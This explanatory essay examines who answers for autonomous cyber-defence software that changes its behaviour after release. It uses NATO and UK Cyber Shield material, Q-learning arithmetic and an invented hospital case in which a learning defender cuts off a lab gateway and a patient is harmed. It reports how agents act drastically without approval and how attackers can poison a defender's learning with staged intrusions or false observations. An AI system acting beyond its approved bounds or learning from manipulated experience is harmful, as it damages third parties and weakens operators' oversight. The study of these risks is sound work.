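# Accountability for autonomous defensive software that adapts its conduct after deployment

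## Defensive software that keeps learning, and what it means to answer for it

Autonomous cyber defence is software that detects attacks on a computer network, then chooses and carries out responses without a human approving each one. NATO set up a research group to design such software in 2016, and in July 2026 Britain published a plan to build it at national scale. Some designs let the software keep changing its behaviour after a customer installs it, based on what it encounters on the customer's network. This seems useful because attackers change their methods too, but an organisation may find itself running software that behaves differently from what it tested and agreed to, even though nobody has edited the code.

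If the changed behaviour hurts someone, people will ask who has to explain it, who deserves blame and who pays. Answering them requires a few fixed terms. The *defender* is the software agent itself, not the security staff who work alongside it. The *developer* is the organisation that builds, trains and supplies the defender, and the *operator* is the organisation that runs it on its network. A *third party* is anyone harmed who neither supplied nor runs the defender. The defender's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. A policy is usually learned in training rather than written by a programmer. Training adjusts the policy to maximise a number, the *reward*, which stands in for what the owners want. For example, the reward might be higher when fewer machines are infected and drop for every service that goes down.

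### What a defender observes and does

The NATO group wrote a reference architecture, a common blueprint that different countries could build to. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) lists the kinds of input such an agent receives and the kinds of action it can take. The inputs are small signals, such as a change to a file, the result of a probe for open ports, or a notice that somebody has opened a web page that exists only as bait.

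The actions range from harmless to drastic. A defender can keep monitoring, check files for tampering, or run a suspicious program in a sandbox, a sealed-off space where the program can do no damage. It can plant decoys, such as a fake password file that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it. It can isolate a host (cut one machine off from the network), delete or quarantine software, and start restoring a damaged system.

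Kott and colleagues walk through an attack on a parked military vehicle. Malware arrives on the maintenance crew's equipment, gets into the computer that manages the vehicle, and starts scanning the other onboard systems for open ports. The defender on that computer detects the scan and alerts the vehicle's other defenders. Another defender, on the battle management system, finds that a configuration file has changed outside the maintenance schedule. The defender on the radios then blocks any configuration change made without special privileges. Eventually the defenders isolate their systems and start recovery, and human technicians come in to trace the source.

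The defender in this story observes only a scan and an altered file, and infers an attack from them. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that an agent will generally not know the state of its surroundings fully or accurately. Administrators also run port scans, so a scan can be innocent. A wrong inference can be harmful. The NATO group does not guarantee that the agent's actions will leave friendly computers working, since an action might "break" the machine, disable important software or corrupt data.

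### Why let it act without asking

The argument from speed is that if an intruder needs minutes and the person who approves responses needs an hour, the approval arrives after the damage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a version of this argument in July 2026, writing that reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities are among the activities that "once took weeks" and can now take minutes (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*). *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019) had already predicted that the complexity, speed and scale of attacks would overwhelm human operators on the battlefield.

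In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, an Estonian working group from government, business and academia agrees that human-paced defence is no longer enough, but holds that the duty to be "lawful, reliable and right" has not changed (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026).

The NATO group wanted autonomy not only for speed but also because a vehicle, ship or drone may have no cyber expert on board and a radio link that the enemy may be jamming. Its design allows for human control where a link exists. In one use case, a defender finds a program behaving suspiciously in the sandbox and queries the command centre on whether to delete it or do something else. If an authenticated reply comes back, the defender checks that it can carry out the order, does so, and reports the result. If no reply comes, it falls back on a local decision. This order of steps matters for anyone who later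 has to justify what the software did.

Kott and colleagues in the NATO group also justify mistakes by arguing that the risk of a defender breaking something has to be weighed against the death or destruction an enemy might cause if the defender did nothing. That is reasonable on a battlefield. On a civilian network, the concerns about jamming and radio silence mostly no longer apply, though the need for speed does, and the people harmed by a mistake may have no part in the fight.

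In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security firm Forescout supports defence at machine speed but warns that in medical and other critical settings the wrong defensive action "can be as disruptive as the attack itself". He works for a vendor, so he has little reason to exaggerate the dangers of automation.

The NCSC has moved towards a narrower position than the speed argument alone would suggest. In September 2026 its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, started his post *One does not simply defend agentically* from a maxim he attributes to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker who breaks a machine loses little, whereas a defending organisation has to live with the result. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that he advises estimating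 the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky first. Often those are tasks in which the software advises a person and changes nothing itself.

### From a NATO research group to Cyber Shield

The NATO group, IST-152, drew scientists from 11 countries and worked from September 2016 until autumn 2019. It distinguished its idea from the Cyber Grand Challenge, an earlier contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The systems that did well in that contest found and repaired flaws in friendly software, whereas NATO's agents would hunt malware that had already got in. When the blueprint's second release appeared in 2019, its authors knew of no existing agent with the capabilities they described, and Théron and Kott estimated that everyday military use was 10 to 15 years away.

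Civilian researchers meanwhile settled on reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a reward. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Alan Turing Institute in London surveyed the field together and called this the leading approach. Researchers train defenders in simulated networks known as "gyms" and can compare results through a public competition called CAGE. The two institutions found that the agents were still rudimentary, with fewer variables to handle than the systems that had mastered Go or video games, and expected working deployments to be years away.

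Two of its requirements for a trustworthy system call for learning after release, because the defender has to keep up with changing threats (adaptability) and work on real networks that do not exactly match the simulation (transferability). Others call for control. Operators must be able to redirect or terminate the system, and it must log its actions and the rationale for them so that people can review them afterwards. That last requirement is harder to meet when the defender's policy keeps changing, because a reviewer needs to know which policy was in force at the time.

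Those forecasts of slow progress predate the current frontier models. In April 2026 the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced plans for a "national cyber shield" amid concern over models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in common software. In May the director of GCHQ, Anne Keast-Butler, confirmed that the agency had drawn up a blueprint. The shield would protect healthcare, among other sectors, and the government planned to have it running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*.

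The fuller plan followed on 7 July. Cyber Shield would pair "red" agents, which probe systems for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend them in real time, joining two lines of work that the NATO group had kept apart. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists six functions that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the system would need: reliable and explainable agents, agents that can cooperate under the authority of individual organisations, automated discovery and repair of vulnerabilities, sharing of insight between organisations, scanning of critical British networks, and rapid national-scale mitigation such as blocking malicious domains. The agents would work within parameters set by their owners, by government bodies or by regulators.

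Most of this remains to be built. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reported that automated scanning exists in some form but fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities does not. The July plan, unlike the May announcement, came with no timeline. The NCSC's annual review, in *Cyber Shield* (2026), still describes a programme to build detection, analysis and response.

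### Four ways a defender can change after release

"Learning" has a loose meaning in this field, so a buyer told only that a product learns knows little about it. Accountability depends on who or what changes the software, and on whether anyone could test the result before it runs on a live network.

1. The developer sends an update. Someone at the developer produced the new version and someone approved it. The NATO blueprint provides for this kind of change too, through a remote controller that can update the agent's software when communications allow. Between updates the defender has a *frozen policy*: it may have come from training, but it no longer changes unless someone installs a new version.
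2. The developer or operator retrains the defender from time to time, say every quarter, on data gathered since the last round. Nobody writes the new behaviour line by line. There is still a gap between training and installation, however, and tests can go in that gap. Kott and colleagues point out that the agent which comes out of training is different from the one that went in, so that people will need new ways to certify and validate it.
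3. The defender changes its own policy from experience on the network it is defending, after release. This is *live learning*. No one has to approve anything for the change to take effect, and unless the operator has arranged for one, no test comes in between.
4. A language-model agent keeps notes. The model underneath can stay frozen, with every one of its internal numbers the same as on the day of release. But after an incident the agent writes a line to a file ("alerts from this machine came before a break-in; act sooner"), and that line becomes part of the input the next time something happens. Some agents can also rewrite their standing instructions. The behaviour changes although the model has not, so a developer could say truthfully that the model is identical and still be leaving out the important part. One advantage is that people can read the notes, which is more than anyone can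 do with a large table of learned weights.

The NATO blueprint leaves the choice between several of these open. Under the heading "Always Learning?", Kott and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the defender does not learn during a mission and relies on databases loaded beforehand, which amounts to a frozen policy. In a second arrangement, the learning functions run but do not affect behaviour, and only collect information about enemy malware for reporting. An organisation could later use this information for retraining. The last arrangement is live learning, in which the agent's databases, policies and even goals change during the mission.

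The formal requirements in the same document include both offline and online learning, so the group clearly wanted the option of live learning. It was less sure how far that learning should go. Kott and colleagues leave open whether an agent should be able to change its original goals, and suggest this part of the design as a natural place to build in ethical and legal guidelines.

Cyber Shield is harder to classify. Haigh's list of its six functions includes agents that detect and contain threats they learn about from one another. The list does not specify whether this means live learning or only a shared list of bad addresses, which would change what a defender recognises but not how it responds. Because the plan is to use frontier AI, agents that keep notes seem at least as likely as the reinforcement learners of the earlier research, but this is a guess about a system that does not exist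 yet.

A commercial product may learn what normal traffic looks like on a particular network while its responses stay fixed. Suppose it scores each connection for strangeness, and a rule written by a person tells it to block anything above 90. The scores shift as the product sees more traffic, but the rule doesn't change. The product's conduct can still drift, because a connection that scored 60 in January may score 95 in June. This drift affects only when the product blocks a connection, and cannot replace the block with another kind of action. A defender that learns its responses can make that replacement, which is where the difficult cases come from. The label "self-learning" fits both kinds of product, so an operator has to ask the developer which parts change after installation and whether the choice of response is among them.

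The NATO and Cyber Shield documents describe designs and intentions, and CSET's survey describes agents trained in simulation. None of them documents the more ambitious kind of defender, one that rewrites its own choice of responses, in everyday service. Some organisations may already run one, but for now the accountability problem is mostly one that organisations can still think about before they buy.

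### The hospital case

The following case is invented. It is deliberately plain, so that the effect of the learning is easy to pick out.

A hospital installs defensive software in January. The hospital's network connects through a gateway to an outside laboratory that analyses blood samples. When the gateway raises three alerts, the software only monitors it. In spring, two intrusions come through the gateway. In June the gateway raises the same three alerts, and the software, which no one has edited, isolates it. The June alerts come from a routine scan. With the gateway cut off, blood results are delayed, a patient is harmed, and the laboratory loses a day's work.

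The hospital is the operator here, the defender's supplier is the developer, and the patient and the laboratory are third parties. The change between January and June is live learning. Two bad outcomes after waiting made isolation the higher-scoring choice, so the policy shifted toward it. One of the NATO sketches would produce something similar with a very simple mechanism. The defender stores past episodes with a value for how each one ended, and before it acts, it looks for a matching episode that ended well enough.

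The defender did not necessarily malfunction. Intruders had come through that gateway twice, and a human analyst who had dealt with the spring intrusions might also have been overly wary in June. But the analyst might have known that the laboratory's results travel through that machine, and called to check. In his September advice, Chismon says one research problem is how to show conclusively that an organisation knows all the routes by which clients connect to its systems. Without that knowledge, nobody can say whether cutting off a gateway is a low-risk action.

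If the defender had instead had a frozen policy, and the developer had sent an update in May that made it isolate gateways on three alerts, the harm in June would have been identical. But the update would have had a version number, a date, probably a release note, and a person at the developer who approved the new behaviour, so an investigator would know where to start. In the original case, the investigator finds the same software that the hospital installed in January, a record of two real intrusions, and a decision that differs from the one the software would have made in January.

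### What it means to answer for it

People use "accountability" for almost anything to do with responsibility, which makes the word less useful. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines it more narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A claim that "the hospital is accountable" is therefore incomplete unless someone specifies to whom and for what.

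The hospital case could involve several forums. A health regulator might question the hospital about the delayed results. The hospital might question the developer, if their contract entitles it to answers and to some remedy when the answers are poor. A court could question both. Each forum would want a different account. The regulator may care most about why a machine carrying blood results could go offline without anyone's approval, and the hospital may care about why the developer shipped a defender whose responses could change this much.

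The defensive software cannot be the actor in this accountability relation, because it has no obligation to answer to anyone and loses nothing if the answer is bad. It can produce a log, which may be indispensable, but a person or organisation has to use that log as evidence when giving an explanation.

Causal responsibility is different and much easier to establish, because it requires only that something contributed to the outcome. The defender's isolation of the gateway caused the delay. So did the routine scan, the hospital's decision in January to install the defender, and the two intruders in spring, without whom the policy would not have changed. Identifying these causes does not by itself show that anyone did anything wrong.

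Roughly, a person deserves blame for a harm only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, that the harm might occur. It may be that no one at the hospital or the developer meets those conditions for the June decision, which philosophers would call a responsibility gap. People can still be accountable when no one is to blame. For example, a hospital manager who did nothing blameworthy can have a duty to appear before the regulator and explain how the defender came to act as it did.

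Legal liability is narrower still. It is an obligation that the law enforces, usually to pay compensation. A company that behaved carefully can still be liable, since some laws make a producer pay for a defective product without proof of fault. Someone can also deserve blame but owe nothing, for instance because the injured person cannot prove that the act caused the harm.

These distinctions matter because an organisation can settle one of the questions and leave the others untouched. An insurer might pay the patient without anyone ever explaining why the gateway went down. A UK government policy paper lists, among the difficulties facing cyber security companies, the question of where accountability will lie if defence comes to rely on autonomous AI. The laboratory lost a day's work, though it neither chose the defender nor ran it. It can write to the hospital and ask what happened, but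 the hospital is accountable to it in Bovens's sense only if some contract, regulator or court can oblige the hospital to reply and can act on an unsatisfactory reply.

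## How learning after release changes what a defender does

Given the same three alerts, the hospital's defender monitored the gateway in January and isolated it in June. A few lines of arithmetic from the simplest form of reinforcement learning can reproduce this change.

### Observation, action, reward

A reinforcement learner repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward. It is trained to maximize the sum of its rewards over many steps. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical set of rewards for a network defender: −2 when an attacker compromises a machine, −1 when the defender restores one (its users lose it for a while), and +0.1 when the defender leaves things alone.

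Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. If the rewards after an action are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the learner maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, delaying a break-in by ten steps cuts its weight to about a third. Training also tends to be split into episodes, short runs that often end after a fixed number of steps. Both choices favour short-term results. Some intruders enter a network months or years before they attack, as Hicks and colleagues point out, so a defender that trains on hundred-step episodes never encounters them in training.

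### Alerts are not intrusions

A network defender sees only scattered evidence of the network's state, so researchers model its task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The model has a set of hidden states (which machines an attacker controls, what the users are doing), a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier history. The model also has rewards, a discount factor, a set of possible observations, and the probability of each observation in each state.

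*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) traces an intrusion that shows how little a defender's observations can reveal. The defender sees a count of alerts for each machine, whether the machine is up, and whether anyone has touched a decoy. It does not see whether the machine is compromised or what the attacker just did. The attacker breaks into a public web server, raising one alert that resembles every other malformed request that morning, then moves on to a time server and a database. An administrator's health check produces a port scan that looks exactly like reconnaissance, and a backup job opens a session that overlaps the attacker's in the log. Isolating the web server early would have stopped the attack, but it would also have disconnected the server's users.

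Designers can partly make up for the missing information by giving the policy a memory. They can feed it the last several observations together or use a neural network that carries information forward, but many do neither. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, to security. Twenty of the papers clearly treated a partly hidden problem as fully visible, and 20 more had a milder version of the same fault.

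In the hospital case, three alerts from the gateway can mean an intruder or a routine scan. A policy that uses only those alerts has to respond to both with whichever action has worked better on average, and that average depends on recent gateway traffic.

### How two intrusions change the choice

Suppose the defender stores a number, Q, for each action it could take on seeing three alerts at the gateway. Q is its running estimate of the reward that follows. After each outcome r, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

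Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between the outcome and the estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the surprise is added to the estimate. Here α is 0.2, so each update moves Q a fifth of the way towards the latest outcome.

At release, waiting (continuing to monitor) has a value of −2 and isolating has a value of −4.5, because isolation always interrupts the laboratory link. The defender chooses the action with the higher value, so it waits. It also waits during the two spring intrusions, which leads to an outcome of −12 each time.

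| Moment | Value of waiting | Value of isolating | Choice at the next three alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in January | −2.0 | −4.5 | Wait |
| After the first intrusion | −2.0 + 0.2 × (−12 + 2.0) = −4.0 | −4.5 | Wait |
| After the second intrusion | −4.0 + 0.2 × (−12 + 4.0) = −5.6 | −4.5 | Isolate |

After the first intrusion, the defender still behaves as it did in January, but the margin in favour of waiting has shrunk from 2.5 to 0.5. Someone who watched only its actions would see no change until after one more bad outcome, when its response would be completely different.

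The size of α strongly affects how quickly the defender's conduct changes. A textbook chapter on *model-free methods* derives the same update from an ordinary average, where the m-th outcome moves the estimate by 1/m of the surprise. If the release value of −2 were an ordinary average over 50 past episodes, it would take 17 intrusions in a row to make isolation look better. With α fixed at 0.2, the last two outcomes carry 36% of the weight in the estimate.

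A constant learning rate is still common, and it suits a network because old evidence there becomes outdated. However, the estimate never settles, since the usual mathematical guarantee of convergence requires the steps to shrink. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver argue that a learner that keeps tracking the best current answer can outperform one that converges, even when the problem stays the same. So the hospital's developer did not necessarily make a mistake in choosing a constant α.

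Whether the switch was a good one depends on how many of these alerts are real intrusions, which the defender cannot observe. If waiting has a value of 0 when the alarm is false, waiting is better as long as fewer than 37.5% of the alerts are real (4.5 divided by 12). The release value of −2 corresponds to a rate of one in six. Two episodes are not enough to tell whether that rate has changed. If it is still one in six, two intrusions in a row will happen by chance about once in 36 tries, and the defender has overreacted. If attackers have discovered the gateway and the rate is now one in two, the defender has adapted correctly.

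The full version of this method, Q-learning, adds the discounted value of the next situation to r, so that an action can get credit for consequences several steps later. Most modern systems also replace the table with a neural network, and some adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In all of these systems, the learner still tends to become less likely to choose an action that turns out worse than estimated.

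### Why the change persists

Once isolation has the higher value, the defender isolates the gateway every time and so gets no new evidence about waiting. The value of waiting stays at −5.6 even if the attackers left in May. June's routine scan doesn't correct it, because the defender isolates the gateway again and never observes that waiting would have been harmless.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. A learner corrects its overestimates because it keeps choosing the overrated option and getting worse results than it expected, but its underestimates last because it avoids the underrated option. Denrell later showed, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, that the bias arises even if the learner only tries the worse-looking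 option less often.

The standard remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking an action that currently looks worse. Suppose the hospital's defender waits at random on 5% of occasions. It will take 20 sets of alerts, on average, for it to wait once. If that wait turns out to be harmless, the value of waiting rises from −5.6 to −4.48, just above the value of isolation, and the defender prefers waiting again. Exploration therefore fixes the persistence, but with α at 0.2 the defender's response depends on its last few outcomes and could change several times in a year.

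Exploration is also much harder to justify on a live network than in a simulator. If the true rate of intrusion is one in six, one in six of these experiments lets an intruder in, and the people harmed include patients who know nothing about the experiment. Forbidding exploration for this reason seems sensible for a hospital, but the learned change will then probably last until a person intervenes.

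The sums above also assume that something reports the −12. This is easy in a simulator, because the program tracks which machines the attacker controls. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, note that a defender which finishes its training beforehand neither has nor needs rewards in operation. A defender that keeps learning does need them, so someone has to build a substitute for the simulator's report. At the hospital, a member of staff might mark an incident as confirmed, perhaps days later, or another security product might do so automatically, though an attacker may be able to forge the evidence. If the defender isolates the gateway at the first sign of trouble, there may be nothing to confirm. McFadden and colleagues list continued access to the true outcome among the assumptions that make a problem tractable for research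 but fail in practice.

### The test networks

Nearly all published evidence about learning defenders comes from artificial networks, which are of two main kinds. A simulated network is a program in which objects represent machines and users. An emulated network runs real software on virtual machines, so it is slower and more expensive but much closer to a real network.

The most widely used simulator is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. It hosts the CAGE challenges, which grew out of defence research cooperation between Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The second, CAGE 2, has become a standard test. Its network has 13 machines in three parts: one for users, one for enterprise servers, and one containing a critical operational server that the attacker tries to disrupt. The defender can examine a machine, set up decoys, remove malicious software or restore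 a machine to a clean state. Of the two scripted attackers, B-line takes the shortest route to the critical server, while Meander takes over everything in one part of the network before moving to the next.

CAGE 4, from 2024, is more realistic. Five defenders each see only their own network segment, the alerts include false alarms and miss some attacks, and actions take different amounts of time. Restoring a machine, for example, takes five steps, during which the defender can do nothing else.

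Hicks and colleagues report that several research groups found fundamental problems in the CAGE 2 code, and that one released a corrected version, CybORG++, with a lightweight variant called MiniCAGE. Another group gave up on extending CAGE 2 and built a new environment, Cyberwheel. Their reasons included a network layout that was hard to change and attackers that were too weak. CAGE 2 scores are useful for comparing defenders, but they are a poor guide to how any of them would perform in a hospital.

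### When the attackers change

The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. Networks are *non-stationary*, meaning that their rules change as attackers pick up new methods, staff install software, and machines come and go. A policy that stays the same can therefore become less effective over time.

McFadden and colleagues measured how a defender's training opponents affect its score in MiniCAGE, where the best possible score is zero. A defender trained only against the B-line attacker scored −19.0 against B-line and −104.1 against another attacker, Meander. Training against both attackers gave scores of −40.2 against B-line and −79.2 against Meander, an improvement against Meander but a much worse result against B-line. Of the 66 papers they reviewed, 23 did not address non-stationarity, most often because they assumed an attacker who never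 changes.

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026), a Vanderbilt University study, provides the strongest case for letting defenders adapt. The researchers started with KEEP, a defender that stops both scripted attackers in CAGE 2 from ever disrupting the critical server. They then gave the attacker two new actions: flooding a machine with traffic, which can serve as a distraction, and using a stealthy exploit that the defender's monitoring catches 10% of the time instead of 95%.

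No script existed for attacking with these tools, so the researchers also trained an attacker. They rewarded it for progress through the stages of an attack: flooding at least three machines, moving from the user machines to the enterprise servers, reaching the operational server, and continuing to disrupt it. Finally, they retrained KEEP against a mixture of this new attacker and the two old ones. The table gives KEEP's average reward over 1,000 episodes, with attacker success in brackets. Attacker success is the share of steps in which the attacker disrupts the critical service.

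| Attacker | KEEP before retraining | KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker with both new actions | −894.1 (0.63) | −39.7 (0) |
| B-line | −14.9 (0) | −21.2 (0) |
| Meander | −16.8 (0) | −18.8 (0) |

A hospital that ran the original KEEP with a frozen policy would have had very little protection once attackers acquired these two tools. Retraining fixed this, but the test used the same attacker that KEEP had retrained against. An attacker newly trained against the retrained KEEP might find another way through. When the stealthy exploit was the only new tool, retraining reduced attacker success from 0.71 to 0.08 rather than to zero.

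Potteiger and colleagues call the losses against the two older attackers marginal, and neither attacker got further than before. But the penalty against B-line grew by 42%, although B-line had not changed. KEEP loses points both when an attacker holds a machine and when KEEP restores one, so the extra penalty could mean slower removal of intruders or more disruption to users, two outcomes that would matter to different people. In either case, a change meant for one attacker altered the defender's results against another, so anyone who approves such a change would need to test the situations that were supposed to stay the same.

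All of this happened in simulation, so the disastrous score of −894 harmed no real network, and the developer could compare the old and new versions before anyone installed either. Live learning has neither advantage. It is also slow. The study's settings call for 500 rounds of 25 episodes of 100 steps, or 1.25 million decisions, which would take about 72 days at one decision every five seconds. The study is good evidence for periodic retraining. Live learning would be justified only if threats changed too quickly for retraining to keep up and the learner needed far less experience than this one.

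### Forgetting

In the hospital example, each value has its own place in a table, so updating the gateway's numbers doesn't change any other machine's numbers. A neural network stores everything in the same set of weights, so training it to handle a new attack may damage its response to an old one. Performance can collapse as a result, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The hospital's defender might learn to deal with the gateway but become worse at dealing with a file server that no one has attacked for a year, and nobody would find out until the next attack on that server.

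*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks but does not respond to them, groups the remedies for forgetting old attacks into three families. A developer can penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, store old examples and mix them into new training, or add new weights for each new task. Adding weights is difficult when the software has to answer quickly. With all three, preserving more of what the network has learned about old attacks leaves it less able to learn new ones.

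A simple remedy is to mix old examples into the training data. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes a defensive model that trains against an attacker which keeps inventing new attacks. Half of each training batch is normal traffic, 20% is newly discovered attacks, 10% is altered versions of those attacks, and 20% is a random sample of every attack found so far. The Vanderbilt researchers similarly kept B-line and Meander in KEEP's retraining, which probably helps explain why its losses against them were small.

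A defender that learns after release cannot choose its training examples this way unless someone gives it a stored library of past attacks. It learns from whatever arrives, and a hospital may go months between real intrusions. It could easily keep a mistaken estimate about the gateway while losing its skill against rare attacks.

Some ways of adapting depend less on accumulated habit. In *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) describe software that keeps an explicit model of the network and a running estimate of its hidden state. A lengthy computation produces a base policy beforehand. During operation, the software uses the model to look ahead from the present situation before it chooses an action. When the network changes, the model changes too, and the lookahead uses the new version without repeating the long computation.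 They prove that this adapts well only under certain conditions, and someone has to supply a reasonably good model. But if the hospital's defender worked like this, the change between January and June might appear as a revised estimate of how often gateway alerts mean an intrusion, which a person could read and dispute.

### The gap between simulator and network

A policy that does well in a simulator may do badly on the network it was meant for. Hicks and colleagues divide this gap into two parts. One is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its users and attackers. If the simulated users are too simple, for instance, the defender may learn to stop attacks in ways that disrupt ordinary work. The other is how designers translate the problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. In some simulators, the defender's observations include whether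 a machine is compromised, which no real monitoring tool can reliably detect.

Small choices in a simulator's design can greatly change a defender's score. Many simulators make the attacker and defender take turns, although they don't on a real network. McFadden and colleagues trained a defender that always moved first. It scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first.

Researchers have rarely measured how much of an agent's performance carries over from a simulator to a more realistic system. Du and Kiekintveld cite the original CybORG report for a success rate of only 66% when policies were moved from the simulator to a matching emulator. A British defence research programme had some success moving an agent from a simulator to a system with real hardware, but only after a lot of engineering work.

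The gap is a reason to want learning on the real network, where a defender trains among its actual users and attackers and cannot be misled by artificial ones. But it would also make its mistakes there. FOE-Dreamer, which Du and Kiekintveld built, is meant to provide part of the benefit without that risk. Instead of a simulator, it uses an emulated company network of eight machines, with real web, database and login services, real exploits, and scripted users who browse, run queries and copy files. The defender receives new observations every five seconds and can isolate a machine, reboot it, increase its logging, deploy a decoy or do nothing. An episode lasts about eight minutes.

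At that pace, experience is scarce, so FOE-Dreamer learns a model of the network to get more from each episode. In every round, it collects episodes with its current policy, updates the model to fit them, and improves the policy on sequences generated by the model, without touching the network. The model is designed to separate the effects of the defender's actions from ordinary user activity, so that a burst of logins does not count for or against an action the defender took at the same time. A separate component infers the type of attacker present from the defender's own observations.

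Du and Kiekintveld trained the defender for three days on a single graphics processor and repeated the training with five random seeds. They tested it against two scripted attackers, a cautious one that withdraws at the first hint of a decoy and a greedy one that carries on. Against the cautious attacker, it scored an average of −48, where closer to zero is better. A rule-based defender that followed standard practice for decoys scored −138, and doing nothing scored −178. Two standard learning methods with the same training time scored −102 and −118. Against the greedy attacker, the trained defender scored −38 and the rule-based one scored −88.

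The three-day figure comes from eight copies of the network running in parallel, so it represents as much as 24 days of experience with an intruder always present. The testbed can also restore its machines from saved copies after an episode, and during training it supplied the attacker's true actions and targets as labels for the part that infers the attacker's type. A hospital cannot restore its network this way and has no such labels. The test attackers were the same two scripted types that FOE-Dreamer had trained against, and neither adapted to the defender or tried to corrupt its learning. Du and Kiekintveld have not tried FOE-Dreamer on a production network, and they warn that the three-day figure may not carry over to one. FOE-Dreamer does not close the gap in research on continuous learning under evolving threats that Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap identify in their 2025 survey, *Towards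 the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence*.

Before the system has identified which attacker it faces, it sometimes alternates between isolating machines and rebooting them, which disrupts users for no benefit. Du and Kiekintveld also observed, though they did not measure it formally, that it learns to choose isolation over rebooting when the two are otherwise equally good, because isolation takes effect in under a second and a reboot takes two to six. Nobody programmed this preference, and an average score would not reveal it. It could matter a good deal at the hospital, since a rebooted gateway normally comes back by itself, while an isolated one stays cut off until someone or something reconnects it.

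## How attackers and badly chosen rewards steer the learning

In the hospital case so far, the defender learned from two real intrusions by attackers who weren't trying to influence its learning. An opponent could also deliberately shape its experience to make it learn the wrong thing. The reward might omit something important, so that even accurate experience leads to a bad response. Or the defender might mistake ordinary noise, such as failing equipment, for an attack. Any of these could end with the gateway cut off in June, but each needs a different repair and would lead an investigator to different people.

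### Staged intrusions

Suppose the spring intruders only wanted the hospital to cut itself off from the laboratory. Twice they set off the three alerts, break in, do enough damage for someone to confirm an incident, and leave. The defender's estimates change exactly as they did after the real intrusions, and it switches to isolating. The attackers don't need to break in again, because anything that sets off the three alerts, including June's routine scan, will now disconnect the laboratory.

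The defender learned only from accurate data, so an audit of the logs would find no tampering. But the defender wrongly treated recent alerts as a fair sample of future ones. The odds of two intrusions happening in a row by chance don't apply when an attacker chooses their timing.

An attacker could also try to use harmless alerts to make the defender slower to react to real intrusions. Ten sets of these alerts would raise the value of waiting from −2 to about −0.2, and it would then take three intrusions rather than two to change the response. This effect is small, and further real intrusions would soon correct it. A switch to isolation tends to persist, so in this example an attacker who wants disruption gets a more lasting result than one who wants to go unnoticed.

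Opponents can have a similar influence without planning it because, as Du and Kiekintveld note, learned defenders tend to overfit to particular opponents. Whether an attacker's part in the harm relieves the hospital or the developer of liability is a separate legal question.

### Experiments with false experience

Researchers studied this problem before the current simulators existed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) used a type of network in which a central program controls the traffic, and a defender can use that program to disconnect or reconnect machines. They emulated 32 machines, three of them already under an attacker's control. Two kinds of learner had to protect a critical server while keeping as many other machines as possible safe and connected. Without interference, one saved 21 machines and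 the other saved 20.

The researchers then corrupted the training. When they reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards, learning took longer, sometimes much longer, but the learners still found the best actions. False observations did far more damage. When one healthy machine could appear compromised and one compromised machine could appear healthy at each step, the learners saved only 3.3 and 4.9 machines on average. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the false observations could affect every experience, while the reversed rewards affected at most 5%.

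Few real attackers would have that much control. Han and colleagues therefore tried attackers who could falsify readings from only a few machines, who had no access to the learner's internals, or who could interfere only in the first three steps of an episode. These attacks were weaker but still worked. Slightly increasing the rewards for actions that had gone well made the learner much less vulnerable. The researchers call this result preliminary and did not test it against an attacker who knew about the countermeasure.

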